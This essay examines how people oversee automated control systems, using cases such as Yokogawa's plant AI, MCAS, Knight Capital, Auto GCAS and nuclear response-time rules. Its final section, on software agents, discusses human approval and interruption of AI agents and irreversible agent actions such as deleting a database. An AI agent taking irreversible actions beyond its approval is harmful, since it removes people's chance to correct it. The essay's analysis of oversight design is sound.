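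A manager at ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the AI had run for four years without model-related problems. That is a long test for a learned controller. If serious failures happened at random once every 16 months on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be about 5 percent. The record can rule out failures that frequent with some confidence, but it is too short to rule out one every 50 years. The plant doesn't rely on this record alone, since it also has safety systems that don't depend on the AI being right.

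The technology has since spread to larger equipment. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase introduction, again with simulator training and with the plant's existing safety functions in place. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports savings of 10 to 15 percent in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 percent in electricity. Using several agents complicates control because each has to respond to a process that the others are changing at the same time.

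AI functions became a standard part of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main plant-control product, on 19 November 2026, according to the company's announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the learned controller runs inside the same field controller as the conventional loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens. Running it there avoids sending data to a distant data centre. It also makes AI control much easier to add, and buyers who get it as a standard function may be tempted to skip the six months of human review.

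### MCAS, a small function that grew

MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed a fixed rule that engineers could read and test. It contained no AI, but it played a central part in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines made it handle differently when its nose was high. To compensate, a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019) and the US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describe how MCAS's authority increased during development.

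| | Early design | As delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acted | High-speed manoeuvres | Low-speed flight as well |
| What triggered it | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing made these changes because flight tests had shown that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. But removing the g-force condition removed a second check, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to correct the movement within seconds.

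On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a workshop had miscalibrated it. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. Both times, MCAS responded correctly to a false reading. Pushing the nose down couldn't correct that reading, so the loop never received a signal to stop, much like the water works' pump when its level sensor stuck at three metres.

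MCAS could also act repeatedly. When the pilots used the electric switches on their control columns to move the stabiliser back, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after they released the switches, it started again if the sensor still read high. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times. The preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators (2019) traces the stabiliser's position on the other flight, using a scale on which lower numbers mean the stabiliser pushes the nose further down.

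| Seconds after MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS moves the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 12 | The pilots move it part of the way back | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 20 | MCAS acts again | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 28 | The pilots move it part of the way back | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 41 | MCAS gives a third command, but the pilots have cut power to the motor | No change |
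| 191 | The motor has power again, and the pilots use it briefly | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 200 | MCAS acts for the last time | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later. Whether pilots could reasonably have recovered is partly a question about human takeover. Boeing had limited the system's authority to 2.5 degrees per movement but hadn't limited the total. A rule that lets an AI agent cut the pump speed by up to 10 percent at a time has the same gap, because seven 10 percent cuts in a row reduce the speed by more than half.

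Not everyone who needed to know about the increase in authority learned of it. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how airlines must train pilots for a new aircraft. The airlines' manuals and training material then left out MCAS.

The FAA required a redesign of MCAS before the aircraft returned to service. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

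## Whether people can take over when automation fails

Boeing expected pilots to correct a false MCAS command within seconds, and the chemical plant in Yokkaichi relied on operators who could switch off the AI and run the column themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why good automation makes taking over harder. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, mostly watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Operators need more skill than usual at that point because the process is already behaving abnormally, but they get less practice as the automation improves.

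Suppose five operators share the shifts at the water works and the AI fails once a month, so each operator takes over two or three times a year. If the supplier improves the AI until it fails once every two years, each operator takes over about once a decade. If they lose so much skill that the chance of a botched takeover rises from 2 percent to 50 percent, the tank still runs dry about once every four years. With a smaller loss of skill, the town would be better off than before. The company therefore can't judge the improvement from the AI's failure rate alone.

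The decline in manual skills may take a generation to show. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day still benefited from the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Operators at Yokkaichi adjusted the valves by hand before the AI took over, but those who joined afterwards may never have done so routinely.

### Watching, understanding and skill

People can have difficulty taking over when automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, distinguishes three breakdowns that can cause it, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

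| What breaks down | At the water works | A remedy that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | The AI has stopped responding, and the operator is doing paperwork | An hour's practice at running the pump by hand |
| Understanding | She hears the alarm but doesn't know what the AI has been doing with the pump | A louder alarm |
| Skill | She knows the tank is too low, but she overcorrects and the level swings | A clearer screen |

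According to research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the pump normally delivers 60 litres a second and can deliver 100. A leak starts and grows by 5 litres a second every hour. The AI speeds up the pump to match, so the tank level stays constant for eight hours. Then the pump reaches its limit and the level starts to fall. The operator takes over with no spare pump capacity and no knowledge of the leak. Similarly, in 1985 the autopilot on a China Airlines jumbo jet was compensating for an engine that had lost thrust. The crew didn't monitor the thrust closely enough, and the aircraft rolled over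 and fell thousands of metres before they recovered it.

Operators need time to understand the state of a process. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once must act on much less information. Wickens adds that people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions a machine chose for them, so someone who has only watched the AI knows less about the present state of the process than someone who has been controlling it.

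Operators who are out of practice first lose the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. If the level swings, an operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction.

### Eighteen experiments

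Wickens calls the trade-off between better normal performance and worse failures the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. He describes an experiment that found this trade-off with a simulated NASA robotic arm. People steered the arm by hand, steered it with a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. The line was correct for six trials, but on the seventh it led into a table and the hazard warning failed. The autopilot gave the best results in the first six trials and the worst in the seventh. The line alone also improved normal performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong.

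In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for the same pattern in 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0. They also ranked the results, treating conditions that didn't differ significantly as tied. Kendall's tau then measured how well the two rankings agreed:

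τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

with an adjustment for ties. A τ of +1 means that a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
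| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Of these results, the benefit in normal conditions has the strongest evidence. Five of the nine experiments in which the automation failed found that more automation made people worse at taking over. The workload result is weak enough that it could be due to chance. τ only compares rankings, so it shows how consistently a measure rose or fell, but not how many seconds or accidents a further step in automation would add.

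The loss was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-authors concluded that where it matters that operators can take over, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. But the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure manual performance after a breakdown. Manzey's group ran both, and one was the life-support study in which students followed wrong diagnoses. The boundary is plausible, and the robotic-arm results fit it, but two laboratory experiments are weak evidence for a design rule.

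### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning had long doubted that such results apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the prediction on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure-relief system using procedure software, which the researchers set to one of four degrees of automation, starting from manual. A relief valve stuck open, so the software couldn't continue to the next step. The crew had to close another valve to stop the loss of coolant, and the same fault returned during the disturbances that followed.

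With more automation, the crews handled the fault no worse, their workload did not visibly change, and their measured awareness improved.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in the same issue of the journal, raised five objections. The main one is that the procedure software never failed. The failure was in a valve, and software that helps a crew through a procedure might well help them deal with a stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued that real accidents often involve automation that works as designed while the equipment around it fails. MCAS fits that description, but it did something dangerous, whereas the nuclear software stopped, which is a fairly obvious sign of trouble.

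The second objection is to how awareness was measured. After each scenario, the operators rated how important certain measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The improvement in awareness is therefore weak evidence that the crews could follow events as they happened.

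Wickens and colleagues also note that the crews reported more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation, and that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. Finally, they object to the small number of crews. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection by adding data from two more scenarios. They again found no effect on response time or task performance, and they put the power of the larger analysis at 94 percent, a figure that depends on the effect size they assumed.

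The laboratory experiments show what happens when an aid fails and its users have only just learned a simple task. The simulator study shows that automating a procedure needn't make trained crews worse at handling broken equipment, which counts against any general rule that more automation makes people worse at taking over. It couldn't show what those crews would do if the software skipped a step or displayed a wrong one, and it could show little about surprise because each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios. Wickens and colleagues call the question open for real workplaces, and that still seems right.

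### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors' skill in real work at four Polish centres. The centres introduced such a system in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

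| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. However, the fall in adenomas per examination could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, didn't change.

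The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were somewhat younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. In an adjusted analysis, the odds of detection were still lower after AI was introduced. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

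Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget it. They may instead have watched less carefully because they had started to wait for the AI's marks on the screen. Other researchers have found that doctors' eyes move less across the image when the AI is on. In a letter replying to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

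A study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors did not get worse at working without the AI over three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved, and the others stayed about the same. *Endoscopy* published an editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, in October 2025. The Okumura study ran much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single centre, and developers of the AI were on the research team. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a long period, which would be necessary to settle the question.

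How much the Polish result matters depends on how often the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If both figures are right, a hospital's overall detection rate rises as long as the AI is on for more than about 43 percent of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues point out in their letter that the doctors who worked without AI in those trials may themselves have got worse through using it at other times. If their rate had already fallen by the full 6 points, the true gain from AI would be only 2.1 points, and the AI would have to be on for about 74 percent of examinations.

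### Practice, displays and early warning

One way to try to preserve people's skills is to have them regularly work without automation. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work or simulation with the AI off. Some operators want to work by hand anyway. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop staff from switching it to manual. But after the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors did 648 examinations without it and 734 with it, and detection without it still fell. If AI did cause that fall, unaided work on nearly half of examinations was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might do better, since doctors usually don't find out when they miss an adenoma in routine work. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals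 to track performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline.

At a plant where manual control is too risky or expensive, operators can practise on a simulator instead. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. A simulator cannot be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. She also warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The students in Manzey's experiment regained their trust after one early failure, so an occasional planned failure may be safe. But that experiment tested whether people catch bad advice, not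 whether they can run a process by hand.

Displays have better experimental support, at least for helping people understand the situation. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several sessions of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's heights graphically, which the ordinary radar screen doesn't. They handled this first failure much better than the others, did slightly better in normal conditions too, and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. Because the display showed the situation itself, they could see the conflict that the aid had missed. At the water works, the equivalent would be a plot of tank level, pump speed and flow into the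 town, which would have exposed the growing leak within hours.

Such a display helps only if it works and someone looks at it. Bainbridge worried that operators would get used to computer displays and then lose them in an emergency, so she favoured a suggestion to wire the main instruments directly to the control panel.

Early handover gives the operator time to rebuild her understanding. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes in what they control, so that they wouldn't hide a fault until it was too late. In the example of the leak, a fixed rule could alert the operator when the pump passes 75 litres a second at a normal tank level. The alert would come after three hours, five hours before the pump reached its limit. The operators Bainbridge described took only 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process. The evidence for early handover is mostly her observation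 of working practice, and the remedy depends on the fault giving some early sign. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, rather than any reliance on the operator. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, nobody should build the process.

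## How speed and reversibility change the danger

Whether a person can rescue a failing process depends on the time to harm and the time to intervene. A human check protects only if the person can stop the action before the damage becomes unavoidable:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time to harm

Equipment can use up much of the available time. Suppose the tank at the water works will be empty in ten minutes, and the valve that would stop it draining takes four minutes to close, because closing it faster could burst the main. The operator then has six minutes for everything else.

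| Process | Time | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A relay disconnects a short-circuited high-voltage line | About a tenth of a second | Nothing |
| An F-16 fighter dives with its pilot unconscious | Under 4 seconds | Call the pilot on the radio |
| TCAS tells two airliners to separate (Überlingen, 2002) | 36 seconds | Follow a rule learned in training |
| Software resets the output of a region's power stations | Every 5 minutes | Compare the new plan with the last one |
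| A reactor crew switches emergency cooling to another water supply (Salem, 1996 procedure) | 11.3 minutes | Carry out a rehearsed procedure |
| Power lines fail one after another (Ohio, 2003) | About an hour | Work out what is wrong and disconnect some customers |

The figures for the relay and the power stations are typical values, and the others come from particular cases. The five minutes between plans for the power stations isn't how long a bad plan takes to cause harm, since the next plan may correct it, or a line may overload before the next plan arrives. The human judgment about the relay comes months earlier, when an engineer chooses the current at which it will trip.

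### The first half hour of a reactor accident

Nuclear engineers have turned this comparison into a design rule. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), an ONR guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, explains the 30-minute rule, under which a plant should stay safe without operator action for about 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system is needed. If a fault could cause harm sooner, the protection should start automatically.

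The guide divides the operators' response into stages, which a safety analysis has to time:

| Moment | What happens |
|---|---|
| T1 | An alarm tells the operators that the plant needs protection |
| Tp | They have understood the problem and are ready to act |
| T2 | The analysis may start to count on them: 30 minutes after T1, or at Tp if that is later |
| Tc | They have finished acting |
| T3 | The last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe |

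The design passes only if the crew finishes the work (Tc) before the deadline for cooling to start (T3). Suppose the alarm sounds one minute into the accident, the crew is ready at minute 12, the work takes six minutes, and cooling must start by minute 34. A real crew would probably finish at minute 18, with 16 minutes to spare. But the owner's analysis can't assume that the crew starts work before minute 31, so the calculated finish is minute 37, three minutes too late. The owner then has to automate the action or change the plant, for instance by adding a larger supply of cooling water, which makes T3 later.

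ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes don't come from a systematic study of how long operators need. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes right after an accident begins, when they are stressed and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. It applies to accidents the designers planned for, but ONR lets analysts use realistic times when they estimate the overall probability of an accident.

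Operators may still act during the half hour, either to start a safety system before it starts automatically or to step in if it fails. But the design shouldn't let them switch off a safety system that is responding correctly. ONR accepts exceptions, such as relying on a crane driver to respond to an alarm. The driver is already paying attention, there are few possible faults, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

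The American Nuclear Society's comparable standard, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set minimum response times and criteria for deciding which actions an operator may take and which need automatic protection. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions.

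The case for fixed times didn't fully convince US regulators. In 1995 NRC staff proposed endorsing the standard to settle a long-standing question about operator actions. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety objected because the standard's technical basis wasn't available for review. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because training and emergency procedures had improved.

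The same document gives a rough estimate of how much automation improves reliability. In 1982 the NRC assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 under the high stress of the first period and once in 1,000 later. On those figures, operators are ten times less likely to fail once they have had time to settle, and automating the early actions makes failure a hundred times less likely. The NRC used these figures in a cost estimate that it called very uncertain.

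The Salem entry in the table shows how easily a plant owner can overestimate its operators. When a reactor leaks coolant, emergency pumps replace it from a storage tank. Before that tank runs out, the crew has to switch the pumps to recirculating water, which took more than ten manual actions at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure, which left 11.3 minutes for the switch. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explains why the agency rejected the owner's justification. In the worst case a valve would fail to close, and the owner's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so nobody had timed a crew dealing with it. The owner's analysis also ignored mistakes the operators might make. The NRC's general position was that operator action can't replace automatic protection of a reactor's safety limits.

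### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made unwanted share trades for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The program, SMARS, followed fixed rules to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock exchanges.

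The fault began with an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in SMARS. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In 2012 Knight wrote a new function to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

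| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | A Knight system starts sending staff automatic emails about a Power Peg error. It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping. Senior staff see large holdings build up in an account |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the fault while SMARS keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then run Power Peg too |
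| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute SMARS kept running, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed these positions.

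Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades collected. The holdings grew at an average of about $2.5 million a second that day, a rate that would have taken them past the limit in less than a second, too fast for any employee to enforce it by hand. Software could have enforced it, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. The screen that staff used to watch the firm's holdings gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

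Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the problem. Senior staff noticed something wrong at the opening, and disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have let them intervene without waiting for a diagnosis, which was the slowest step. The emails could have helped even more, since they began almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

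Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. At the time of the accident, the rule already required brokers to block orders that would take them past preset financial limits, but Knight had no working control to do this.

### When waiting for a person is the danger

A reactor's automatic shutdown system acts without approval because damage could begin while the crew is still reading the alarms. In a fighter aircraft, the pilot may be unconscious and unable to approve the system's action.

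Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a US Air Force training flight in which a student blacked out during a turn at more than eight times the normal force of gravity. His F-16 fell from more than three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, with less than four seconds left before impact. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet upright and put it into a climb. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, seems to describe the same flight and adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder.

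Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and then hands back control. The pilot can override it. Its designers gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and repeated automatic pull-ups would get in their way. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment, which also gives the pilot as much time as possible to react.

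In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS pulled up 1,670 times without a failure. If the tests resembled real flying, the failure rate is unlikely to be above about one in 560. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Three-quarters of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the US Air Force's research laboratory says in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98 percent of these.

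Those figures come from the system's developers, and a list of rescues leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, probably nothing else would have saved a pilot who was unconscious four seconds from the ground.

Auto GCAS and MCAS both move an aircraft without the pilot's approval, but a false activation of MCAS is much more dangerous. Auto GCAS acts when doing nothing would almost certainly be fatal, and a needless pull-up usually interrupts the flight for only a few seconds. MCAS acted in ordinary flight, and a false activation pushed the nose towards the ground. The shortage of time was a good reason to give Auto GCAS its authority only because a pull-up is fairly safe.

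The Air Force also took a long time to adopt the system. According to Shapiro, it worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of its own accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data didn't include flying hours, so nobody could have calculated accident rates from it. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. The system entered service in 2014, and some of the pilots who died in the meantime might have survived with it.

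### What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility depends on whether anyone can undo an action, what that costs and how soon they must do it.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Cost | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI slows the pump too much | Yes | Almost none | Before the tank runs low |
| The AI adds too much disinfectant | Yes, by draining the treated water | A tank of water | Before the water leaves the works |
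| SMARS buys unwanted shares | Partly, by selling them | The fall in price | None, but the price may keep falling |
| A crew launches a ballistic missile | No | | |

The missile is the extreme case, which helps explain why governments treat nuclear launch separately from other military decisions. A disinfectant overdose can be reversed only for a limited time. If the water spends 40 minutes in the treatment tank, an operator who notices the overdose after ten minutes loses some water, but one who notices after an hour has to warn the town.

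Two papers on AI agents describe reversibility differently. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats it as a property of the action, which depends on how hard the action is to undo in practice, whoever authorised it. The paper classes drafts and pending records as easier to undo than payments and final submissions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, argues that reversibility falls as an agent gets more autonomy.

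A manager's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover. But when nobody watches each step, people discover mistakes later, and by then it is too late to undo some of them. An operator has a better chance of undoing an overdose of disinfectant if she is watching when it happens.

According to Zheng and colleagues, changes that an agent commits to a code repository can count as reversible because the repository keeps the earlier versions, but control commands that an agent sends to a chemical process can't. However, if another program installs each code change on live equipment, restoring the old code won't undo what the equipment has already done.

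Restoring an earlier version can also do harm. Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from seven servers, which spread the problem to all eight. The old version was dangerous because that morning's orders used the setting that activated Power Peg. A company that relies on going back to an earlier state needs to test that it still works with everything that has changed since.

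### Systems that cannot simply stop

A safe state is a condition that a system can stay in without causing serious harm. A crane has one because it can usually stop with its load hanging. A stopped train is also in a safe state, unless it is in a burning tunnel. An operator who doesn't understand what is happening can put such a system into its safe state first and find the fault later.

Many critical systems have no safe state within easy reach:

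| System | What happens if it stops | Nearest safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction ends, but the fuel keeps producing heat | Shut down, with cooling that continues for as long as the fuel needs it |
| Aircraft in flight | It falls | On the ground |
| Power grid | Hospitals, pumps and telephones lose power | Running, perhaps with some customers disconnected |
| Trading program | It sends no new orders, but the firm keeps whatever it has bought | Disconnected, with the holdings sold |

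Salem's crew had so much to do after the automatic shutdown because it quickly stopped the chain reaction, but the reactor still had to be cooled. Auto GCAS can't take an F-16 to a safe state either. It puts the aircraft on a safer path, and the pilot still has to land.

The least bad choice for a grid may be to shut down part of it. FirstEnergy could have done this in 2003, but someone would have had to deliberately cut off thousands of customers to prevent a collapse that was not certain to happen.

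An AI that controls a system with no safe state is harder to overrule. An aircraft or a power grid still needs control every second after the AI is turned off, so something else has to take over immediately. This could be a simpler controller, like the conventional rules that took over from Google's cooling AI, or a crew with recent practice. If neither is available, the operator's right to switch off the AI has little value.

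### Waiting, and many small steps

When an AI is uncertain, pausing to ask for help is usually cautious if the process has a safe state. In other processes, waiting can itself cause harm. If the east main at the water works has burst and the AI waits for the operator's approval until the tank is empty, she can't undo the delay by approving later. An operator who refuses good advice can cause the same kind of harm. Engineers who assess an AI's authority should ask how easily the effects of doing nothing could be reversed, as well as those of the proposed action.

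Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. Knight could have reversed any one of its 4 million trades for almost nothing by making the opposite trade, but reversing all of them was expensive because its own orders had moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, it made more than half of all the trades during those 45 minutes, and their prices moved by more than 10 percent. Selling everything back at once would have pushed the prices against Knight again.

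A series of small steps can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose an agent at the water works is allowed to delete one old backup of the control system each week to save space, and there are ten backups. The first nine deletions do little harm because a copy remains, but the tenth leaves nothing to restore. A reviewer who looked at each request separately would see no difference between the tenth and the others.

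A check on single actions misses harm that builds up over many of them, so somebody has to keep a running total. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. Such a control would have shown that a few hundred incoming orders had generated millions of outgoing ones.

### Software agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often AI agents take actions that look irreversible. It analysed 998,481 tool calls, each a request from a model to other software, such as to read a file or send a message. The calls came from agents that customers had built with Anthropic's Claude models.

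| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |

Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them. They found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73 percent is probably too high. They also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions are unusually easy to restore, so the share of irreversible actions may well be higher in other fields.

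A figure of 0.8 percent sounds small, but an agent may make many calls to finish one job. If each call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action with probability

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

An agent that answers customers probably makes many irreversible calls, while one that edits code makes few. Most of these calls do no damage. A sent email may be impossible to recall, for example, but there is usually nothing wrong with it. The study's larger limitation is that Anthropic could examine calls only one at a time, so it couldn't detect a series of reversible steps that led to an irreversible result.

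Anthropic tracked whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer.

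Relying on interruption seems reasonable for most programming, because a user who spots a bad edit can restore the old version. It is a poor safeguard against irreversible actions, since a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Approval still works for those commands because it comes before they run. The middle level of Zheng and colleagues' framework similarly requires a person's approval for an agent's action unless someone can reverse it or has prepared another way to limit the damage.

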